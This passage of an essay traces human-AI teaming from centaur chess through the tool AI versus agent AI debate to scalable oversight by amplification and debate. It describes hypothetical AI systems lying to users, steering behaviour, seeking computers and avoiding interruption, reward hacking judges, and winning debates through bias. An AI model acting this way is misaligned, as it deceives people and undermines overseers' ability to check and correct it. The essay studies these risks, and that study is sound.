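By 2017 the gap had closed. In a $20,000 online event that year, the best engine-only entry had a performance rating of 2600 and the best centaur 2589, by a participant's calculation in TalkChess' *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (2017). With an 11-point difference, the higher-rated side is expected to score less than 52 percent. In *$20,000 ICUC*, the same participant, Ozymandias, thought centaurs still played slightly better, but called the choice between the two "more a question of style than one of strength". But another player said he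 got better results as a centaur, because he could pick aggressive moves from those the engines rated highly.

The human advantage therefore seems to have become too small to measure some time between 2014 and 2017. Gwern may still be right that human slips decided many games from about 2007, since a team that loses points through slips can gain more through preparation. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, complained that reports on the 2014 event praised the quality of play and ignored the effect of missed games and blunders.

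### Correspondence chess

If a person can still add something to an engine's play, correspondence chess should give them the best chance. In the world championship final that ran from 2020 to 2022, players had 50 days for every ten moves and could use engines throughout. The American Jon Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. Edwards (2023) acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of the two wins came from a clerical error. In 1996, before engines were strong enough to matter much, he had won a North American event with nine more wins than losses.

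*32nd ICCF WC statistics* records 119 draws in the 136 games of that final, and one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, the draw rate was 97 percent. TalkChess' *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) reports that the next final had produced 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98 percent in many correspondence tournaments.

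| Event | Share of games drawn | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle final, June 2007 | 62% | Nickel |
| Freestyle Battle, 2014, after 18 rounds | about 67% | Nickel |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | 89% | TalkChess |
| Correspondence world final, 2020–2022 | 87.5% (97% without one player) | *32nd ICCF WC statistics* |
| Many correspondence tournaments, 2025 | about 98% | Nickel |

People may still contribute something even when the draw rate is near 100 percent. Chess is very probably a draw with best play, so once both sides can defend well enough, a slightly better move no longer changes the result. These events also have no comparison group of engines playing alone, so they cannot show how much the people add.

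Edwards (2023) maintained in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that people still had something to offer, and described the new ideas in his recent games as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thought engines were weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. In one game from the final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a single pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan and drew, so even if he saw further than the engines, it did not win him the game.

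A program has also replaced people in choosing between engines that disagree, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

### What carries over to open-ended work

Gwern predicted that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. Freestyle teams were ahead in 2005 and apparently still ahead in 2014, so the forecast was roughly right for chess. In the comments under avturchin (2018), *Gwern about centaurs*, one reader replied that games with limited options and full information reveal little about human work as a whole. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have told people to generalise from them. Gwern's answer is fair, because any limit on generalising from chess applies equally to Kasparov's lesson about process.

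The formula for overrides applies outside chess, but the numbers may be very different. In chess, both players and both engines see the whole board, so a person's only possible advantage is better judgement of the same facts. A doctor planning a drug trial may know that a hospital is about to close when the AI system has not been told. A correct override could then save the whole trial, so the doctor would not need to be right nearly as often as a chess player. The doctor loses this advantage once the system has the information.

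People in open-ended work also find it harder to discover that they are making the results worse. Chess players could compare human-computer teams with engines playing alone after a weekend of games. A company whose managers regularly overrule an AI system may never learn what would have happened if they hadn't, so it might keep them in the process for years after they stopped helping, or remove them too early.

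Chess offers some reassurance about deskilling. Kasparov pointed out that Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster, at 15, stood until 1991, and that younger players then broke it twenty times by 2010. He credited databases and strong engines that children could play against at home. These players trained with machines but had to compete without them, which many professions do not require.

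Deciding what to aim for may be the human role that lasts longest, but it is the one chess tests least well, because the rules set the goal before a game begins. Correspondence players who were tired of draws began to change those rules. A tournament that started in November 2025 gives five points for a win and splits a draw 3–1 if one side finishes with more material, or 2–2 if neither does. An engine can learn to play for the extra point, but the players still have to decide whether they prefer the new game.

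## 2011 to 2016: the proposal for tool AI and the objections to it

The chess engine Rybka could list good moves with a score for each and let a player choose, or it could play by itself, as it did in 2007 under the name Mission Control. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that developers could use far more powerful AI in either way, and that leaving the choice to a person would be much safer.

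Karnofsky came to this view while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small charity that wanted to ensure that any AI smarter than people would have values close to human ones. In an exchange of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he put the idea to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gives a fuller version. Both texts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tallinn took to mean a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. This is roughly superintelligent capability.

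### Compute, then display

Karnofsky's sketch of 2011 takes a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. It goes through the possible actions one by one, predicts from a fixed body of data what each would lead to, scores the result and remembers the best action so far. In symbols, it looks for the action *a* that maximises

*U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)),

where *D* is the data, *f* the prediction and *U* the score. A tool displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives that also scored well. An agent carries it out. Only the last step differs, so Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose either version whenever the calculation is a separate step, as it was in nearly all the software he knew.

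Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect Google Maps to trick the driver, because it has no overall quantity to maximize. He thought the same would hold for an AGI built this way, and that it would be a category error to say it "wanted" anything. It might misread a question and rank the wrong plan first, but it would not try to deceive anyone. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, the tool would have no wish to escape, so people would not need to confine it.

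The institute's own plan was to work out the right values, build them into an agent and switch it on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for the figure, but he reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no trial run. With a tool, people could look at a plan, try part of it and ask again.

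He told Tallinn that the tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and that the first reckless owner might use it to take over the world. His proposal therefore addresses the danger from machines that pursue their own goals, but leaves the danger from people unchanged or makes it worse.

Karnofsky also expected that in any given field a team of people and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. Such teams could then study how to make later systems safe, using far better tools than the institute had. Tool AI would therefore be useful even if it were only a stage on the way to agents, provided the stage lasted long enough to do this work.

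### Tallinn's doubts

Tallinn worried mainly about the prediction function, which Karnofsky described as a plain calculation, perhaps the brain's method of prediction running on better hardware. Tallinn replied that assuming a function able to predict everything an AGI must predict only hid all the problems inside it. He asked what the system would do with a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, and what would prevent harmful side effects while it worked on the answer. Karnofsky answered that people constantly consider actions without performing them, so a program can too.

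That is a good answer about a function that only calculates, but it does not explain how to build one or how to tell whether a finished system is one. Developers only partly understand how today's large trained networks work, so they have to limit side effects from outside, by restricting what the system can access while it computes.

Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a main loop that repeatedly queries it for the best action and then carries that action out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work but doubted that a sensible owner would do it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

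By the end of their exchange, Tallinn thought Karnofsky's view depended on three conditions: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He gave the combination less than a 10 percent chance based only on the number of conditions, and probably less than 1 percent after considering other evidence. But the number of conditions alone doesn't justify an estimate below 10 percent. Three independent conditions with an 80 percent chance each would all hold 51 percent of the time, and to get below 10 percent, each would need a chance of about 46 percent or less. Tallinn must have doubted the conditions themselves. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position and thought they mostly disagreed about how people would behave.

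In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky answered three related objections. The first was that AGI will come from a program rewriting itself and so must be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of improvements and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a system must go out and collect data to make good predictions. He replied that it could work with the data it had and explain what other data would help. The third was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such people would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures against them. Proposals since 2025 to enforce tool status by law take up this idea.

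### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied within months. He first argued that a planner for general problems could never score every possible plan, since even Google Maps does not score every possible route. It would need shortcuts to choose which plans to consider, so what the user sees would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the score. For hard problems, finding good shortcuts takes research. Mathematicians and programmers, for example, took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. A planner that could outdo people at such work would have to invent algorithms, write programs and run them, as well as rank options.

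His second point was that people might not understand the plans a tool AI displays. The full reason for one of Deep Blue's chess moves was a tree of billions of positions. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. After a dozen such answers, the owners might require plans to be understandable, and the program would then have to score how its words affect the reader.

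Yudkowsky adopted a commenter's example of how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct. A program that scores answers only on accuracy and cost would rate this one highly. If it scored them on how good their outcomes were, it might rate a useful lie above the truth.

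A reader in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether *f* in Karnofsky's formula should predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program displays it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail tomorrow could come true because depositors read it and withdraw their money. A tool that ignores the effect of its own words will be wrong when those words change what people do. If it accounts for that effect, it is choosing words for what they do to the world, which is close to acting.

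Yudkowsky's argument shows that human approval protects people only as far as they can judge what they approve, and this ability varies greatly by task. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube in a minute, a computer can check a formal proof, and a laboratory can make a proposed protein and test it on cells. In all these cases, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, so a tool could be superhuman without its users having to trust it much. A 20-year plan for a national economy is harder to check because the results come in only after the country has followed the plan.

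A planner that ranks plans partly by how good they look to reviewers will also cause reviewers to miss more errors, because flawed plans that look good will rise to the top. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a serious hidden flaw and that reviewers catch nine flaws out of ten. They would miss one flawed plan in 10,000 chosen at random, but more in 10,000 that the planner ranked highly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people check less as they come to trust a tool, and cites the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may omit the most important drawback.

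Karnofsky thought that good interfaces could solve much of this. Yudkowsky pointed out that the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, so its output would be much harder to explain than that of Google Maps. Karnofsky guessed in reply that its developers had good interfaces for seeing why it made its recommendations. By 2016 he had given up part of his position. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led, he said that deep learning seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still thought that tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that they would be infeasible.

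### Plans that call for an agent

Armstrong's own objection, in *Tools want to become agents*, applies even when people can understand the tool's plan. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the cleverest and fastest of them. The best plan for almost any goal therefore includes letting the AI act, and the advantage of such a plan grows as the AI improves. For example, if a drug company asks how to recruit 2,000 patients by June, letting the AI write to every hospital day and night will work better than hiring ten new coordinators.

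If a tool AI lists "make me an agent" as its top option, the user can say no. Armstrong's more worrying cases are less obvious. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into another program. People might also come to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so regularly, that it in effect acts through them.

Commenters objected that a tool told to find a plan and stop will stop. One wrote that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains. He is right, but his post also calls the tool "motivated" to become an agent, which assumes preferences that Karnofsky's design leaves out. The argument works without those preferences, as long as the tool ranks plans by how well they achieve the goal.

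Designers could tell the tool to ignore plans that use AI as an agent, but those may be the most effective plans, and the tool's owners could still think of them on their own. Armstrong's argument is therefore mostly a prediction that people will be tempted to use AI as an agent, and the tool's advice only strengthens that temptation.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the danger could come earlier, before anyone sees a plan. To solve hard problems, software may need to manage its own search by deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. A powerful enough search for better search methods might reveal that the software would succeed more often if it had more computers and nobody could interrupt it. If the software acted on this, the catastrophe would come while it was still working out the answer. In the passages that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent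 AIs* quotes, he concluded that the safety of tool AI may be illusory, and that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria will determine its output.

Yudkowsky had argued on similar lines before 2012 that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed to existing software, which searches without doing anything else. Both sides can be right about different systems. A search that can only change numbers in its own memory may come up with a plan to seize more computers, but it cannot carry it out unless it can also open network connections or run programs on other machines. Bostrom's scenario therefore depends on what the system can do during the first step, and a tool that browses the web and runs code before it answers has lost some of the protection that Karnofsky had in mind.

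Bostrom's advice to build an agent openly is attractive only if programmers can write down good criteria for it. Karnofsky estimated a 90 percent chance that they can't. Programmers also cannot fully read the criteria in a trained network, whether it is built as a tool or as an agent, so the advantage Bostrom saw in an openly built agent is smaller than it looked in 2014.

### The cost of waiting for people

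In an essay first published in 2016 and revised since, Gwern grants that tools might be safer but argues that people will not stay with them, for two reasons. The first is economic. People want to reach their destination more than they want directions, and they want the profit more than the stock tip. An agent delivers these results directly and saves people the time they spend checking and carrying out advice.

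Gwern measures the cost of the human step with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people take up a share *h* of the time and the rest runs *s* times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Gwern's own example is automated trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions. If human review takes 20 percent of the time and everything else becomes 10 times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster, and the limit is 5 times however fast the rest becomes.

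| Speed-up of the AI's part | Whole process with review | Whole process without review | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 12.5 | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 125 | 26 times |

The last column matters most for the future of tools. At first a company gains little by dropping the reviewer, and may keep one out of caution. As the AI improves, a reviewer working at the same pace slows the company down more and more.

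The law applies in full only when each step has to wait for the one before. If the jobs are separate, a company can hire more reviewers. It would need two and a half reviewers for each AI system to keep up if the AI's part ran 10 times faster, and 25 if it ran 100 times faster. Review then costs wages but does not slow the business down. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem for traders and armies, because they have to respond to an opponent's last move.

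Whether a company should keep review also depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose every finished job earns the same amount and review catches nine in ten serious mistakes. With the AI's part running 10 times faster, the company finishes 3.5 times as many jobs without review as with it. It still earns more with review if unreviewed mistakes cost an average of more than about 74 percent of a job's earnings per job. If one job in 1,000 goes badly wrong, each failure would have to cost more than about 735 jobs earn. A mistake in advertising copy rarely costs that much, but a mistake in a drug trial easily could. A company counts only its own losses, though, so it may drop review where other people bear the damage, even though society would be better off keeping it.

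Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may slow the change or stop it in places, but argues that the pressure would remain. As evidence, Gwern cites the American armed forces, which had promised to keep a person in every decision to kill. Gwern writes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Drexler later took the opposite view, expecting collections of narrow AI services to win economically.

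### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can choose what to examine, how long to think about it and which data to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. Testing every degree in turn could take 1,000 tests, but testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes 10, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε for a learner given random examples, but only like log(1/ε) for one that picks its own.

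The Go program AlphaGo is a larger example. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman after it played against itself and reached positions that had never occurred in human games.

Gwern adds a short proof that agents can never perform worse than tools. An agent can choose to only give answers, so it can always match a tool, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only best performance, and a slightly less capable tool could still be the better choice if it is much safer.

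Many of these choices are compatible with Karnofsky's proposal. A network that selects which words in a sentence to focus on makes choices without acting on the world. AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer, so developers could train a system that way and then use it as a tool. People can also carry out the experiments a tool chooses. If the tool suggests a temperature and a technician runs the test and types in the result, the search still takes 10 tests. Each test takes longer because the tool has to wait for the technician, so the limit described by Amdahl's law still applies. Gwern's second argument adds most where a system must learn from millions of actions in the real world and no simulation is good enough. Karnofsky himself had told Tallinn that a simulation good enough to teach general intelligence by trial and error seemed infeasible.

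The essay's most awkward case for Karnofsky is YouTube's recommender, which acts only by showing a list of videos. The viewer picks one, just as a driver picks a route. YouTube's engineers had trained the recommender to predict what a viewer would watch next. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions bring, to make it account for how its recommendations affected what people did later. The work's lead author said that the new version could "lead the users toward a different state" and called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

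Google Maps may not be a pure tool either. Gwern points out that Google makes money when people use it and presumably keeps testing changes on them, and that the millions of drivers who follow its routes alter the traffic it measures. A person chooses at every step in both products, but what they see may come from training that rewards changing their behaviour. If so, Karnofsky's reason for trusting the display no longer holds.

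### Prediction as the heavy work

For several years after 2016, AI progress went against Gwern's second argument. Large language models gained very general abilities from predicting the next piece of text in a fixed collection, without acting on anything. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares these models to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but in a forklift he would be stronger than she is. The strength belongs to the person and the machine together, and the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak thought that a text predictor could supply intelligence in the same way, to a person or to another AI.

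Barak based his argument on how computing power is used. For models like GPT-3.5, he wrote, 99.9 percent of it went into training the predictor, and a light "adapter" on top made the chatbot. Training may require trillions of small adjustments, too many for a system that had to act and wait for a result before each one. At one action a second, the 3.6 trillion steps he mentioned would take about 114,000 years, although many copies could share the work. Barak did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, or that a person must always stay in the loop. He expected people to build agents, but with most of their intelligence coming from a predictor that many other agents could use too. He thought this made many competing agents more likely than a single dominant one, but added that having many might not be safer.

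A commenter replied that prediction might in the limit produce agency anyway, especially if the model learned to predict the actions of earlier agents. Gwern had a related worry after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only on text. The commenter also noted that people were already turning predictive models into agents, and that competition pushed them to.

Barak's figure does not settle how safe such a system is, because a part that uses little of the computing power can still control what the system does. If the layer that turns a predictor into an agent is small, a developer can leave it off and keep nearly all of the capability, which supports Karnofsky. But anyone with access to the predictor can also add the layer with little computing power, which supports Tallinn and Gwern. Since 2023 developers have also enlarged this layer by putting much more computing power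 into reinforcement learning, so 99.9 percent is no longer a reliable guide to how the newest models acquire their abilities.

### From answering to acting

Around 2023, commenters in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* considered who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since AI had become more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". On rereading, the same commenter thought Karnofsky had argued only that AI need not be an agent, and that this had proved right so far. Another thought development was heading towards agents by default. This commenter would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to hold them back.

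The five years are not over, but the best systems already do more than autocomplete. By 2026 the leading AI companies sell coding agents that edit files, run tests and correct their own errors over many steps without asking for permission at each one. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, so people were in fact tempted to connect the map to the car.

This bears out Gwern's forecast of what companies would build and customers would buy. It is weaker evidence that tools must be less intelligent than agents, because the same models that run as agents also answer questions in a chat window, much as Rybka could both advise and play. Karnofsky was right that one system could work in either mode, but wrong to expect that most owners would be content to have it only display its results.

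## 2018 onwards: building superhuman judgement out of many small steps

Yudkowsky had objected that people cannot usefully approve a plan they are unable to judge. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways to address this by breaking a judgement too large for a person into smaller ones that a person can make. In one, a person splits a question among AI assistants. In the other, two AIs argue and a person decides who won. Drexler added a third idea in 2019, a collection of AI services that each do a limited job and together can do any job. If these ideas work, people could direct and check work far beyond their own ability without following all of it.

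### Splitting a question among assistants

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called the first method iterated amplification. They designed it for tasks that no person can do well or judge alone, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A model that imitates human opinions will copy human mistakes, and one that learns from results has to wait ten years for each one.

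The model starts out answering at random, so in the first round a person answers simple questions, such as what it costs to maintain a mile of tramway, without its help. The model trains on those answers until it can give them itself. In the second round, the person gets a harder question, such as which tramway design will cost less, and splits it into three: what construction will cost, what maintenance will cost, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. Three copies of the model answer these questions, and the person combines their answers into one. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly when asked the harder question.

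Each copy can now do what the person and three copies did together, so the person can move on to a harder question, such as which design is better overall. If every question splits into three, the model imitates one person after the first round, four after the second and 13 after the third. After ten rounds it imitates a team of 29,524, provided nothing goes wrong.

The person does only a small part of this work, because a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers. But the method still needs the person, because no outside score defines a good transport system. The model can learn what people value only from how a person weighs one answer against another.

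Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five puzzles with known answers. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. Shuffling 32 times is the same as shuffling 16 times and then another 16, so each question splits into two easier ones. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But that procedure was a short program, not a person. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the experiments show that the training cycle can work but provide no evidence that people can split real problems.

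The finished model answers a question directly, without splitting it into smaller ones. People take part in its training but need not be involved when someone uses it. Iterated amplification is therefore a way to build a tool or an agent that has learned human judgement. It would be augmentation only if people kept working within the tree of questions.

### Insights that do not split

Some discoveries may depend on one mind holding the whole problem at once. A mathematician who has spent a year on a proof has an understanding that a helper with one small question never gets. If the discovery requires that understanding, splitting the problem among many helpers will not produce it.

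The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a trial with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. When people judged only the overall claim, they did no better than chance. When the group judged arguments one or two levels deep, its combined verdicts were more accurate, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible even in isolation. The trial used prewritten arguments, so it did not test whether a group can reach an insight through such small steps. In informal relay games, players tried to solve hard maths problems by each working briefly and then handing over to the next. They struggled, but this may have been because of the problems, the teams or the software.

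Christiano and colleagues replied to this objection in advance. They argued that the splitting need not be efficient, because even if ten copies together do only slightly better than one, the model can still learn from them and start the next round from a higher level. The copies can also work one after another, so later ones build on what earlier ones found. And because the model learns only the final answers, it may find its own shortcuts to them that treat the problem as a whole.

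This last reply gives up some of the checking. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, pointed out that experts are often right to be 90 percent confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. The same may be true of a model. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI may be able to judge a short piece of reasoning that would be too long for it to write out in a form people can judge. If the version for people grew as the cube of the short one, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. People would then have to trust the AI's insight or find some other test of it, such as an experiment.

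### Small errors in long chains

Problems that do split well are also vulnerable to errors that accumulate across steps. If a task has 100 steps, each right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of the time. If someone checks each step and repairs nine errors in ten, each step is right 99.9 percent of the time and the whole task succeeds 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 steps, the success rate falls back to 37 percent, so the check allows only about ten times as many steps for the same reliability.

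Repeated voting can do much better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their program asked a small language model for the next step again and again until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and makes only one kind of mistake, the winning answer is right with probability

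1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, each extra vote makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead in votes | Errors per step | 100 steps all right | 1,048,575 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need not take much more computation per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, which got roughly one in a thousand of its short answers wrong. The program made every move correctly, whereas models working alone went wrong within a few hundred steps.

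Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent, waiting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the success rate to 23 percent. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves went wrong far more often than average. They reduced the problem by discarding replies that were very long or badly formatted, but one move still took 18 rounds. They had also given the model the strategy for the puzzle, so the experiment tested only whether it could carry out a plan. And each move had one correct answer that votes could match exactly, which is not true of most decisions about public transport.

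### Two AIs and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using opponents in place of assistants. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

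In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not every argument for every destination. But each debater picks the reply it thinks most damaging, so if both are good enough, this one line is evidence about the arguments the judge didn't hear. Similarly, watching one game between two Go champions helps an amateur see who is stronger.

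Counting prime numbers gives a more exact example. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob chooses again. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice cannot win with any false total, even though the judge only adds figures and tests one number.

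In complexity theory, a judge who can check only a finished answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Debate lets the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and covers whatever a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect debaters, and in the original version an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more.

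A later result addresses Gwern's main argument against tools, the time lost waiting for people. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for a calculation with *s* elementary operations, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a million operations that is 23 bits, and doubling the calculation adds only one more. The result doesn't estimate working hours, because human judges read arguments rather than bits, but it shows that human checking need not grow in proportion to the work.

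Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. However, these debaters could only reveal real pixels, while debaters who argue in sentences can present false evidence.

### How well judges do

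Debates in ordinary language gave mixed results at first. In 2022, debates of one or two rounds about short stories did not make human judges more accurate, but in 2023 debates on the same questions did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three differences that might explain this: the later judges could not read the story at all, could ask questions, and could let the debate run until they were ready to decide. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In these successful experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, so they may have helped mainly by passing on information. A superhuman AI's advantage could instead be that it reasons better about facts that everyone has. Another 2024 experiment found no consistent benefit from debate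 when the debaters and judge all had the same facts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on debates that involved no hidden text. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short speeches, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group gained 16 points but finished only 9 points ahead, because it happened to start 10 points lower.

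An accuracy of 57.6 percent on a question with two possible answers is also far too low to rely on. If every judge had that chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, one answer would need a lead of 15 votes to be 99 percent certain, which would take about 97 judgements on average. In practice, people share misconceptions, and on a question where most are wrong, more votes make the result worse. Carro and colleagues did get their best result from small groups in which each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

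Debaters can also win without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changes in the style of argument moved their verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. At most one side used such a style in each debate, and the researchers kept only the debates in which it had swayed at least one AI judge. The effect might shrink if both sides used such styles, as two well-trained debaters probably would.

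Few developers could have people judge every debate in training, so a weaker AI would often have to be the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped some AI judges and not others. When the judges were not prompted towards a belief, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model trains on such verdicts for a long time. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to win its judge's approval without getting better at the task. The model trained on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.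 When the model had to face a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of these problems itself, so it helped train a model better than itself. But the model trained without a critic also surpassed the judge, and the critic added only 2 points at the peak. The critic was more useful for preventing the later decline, because developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct.

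In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four ways to oversee a stronger system, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). With the same gap in strength between overseer and system, debate succeeded more often than the other three methods, but all four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Flaws that nobody can find

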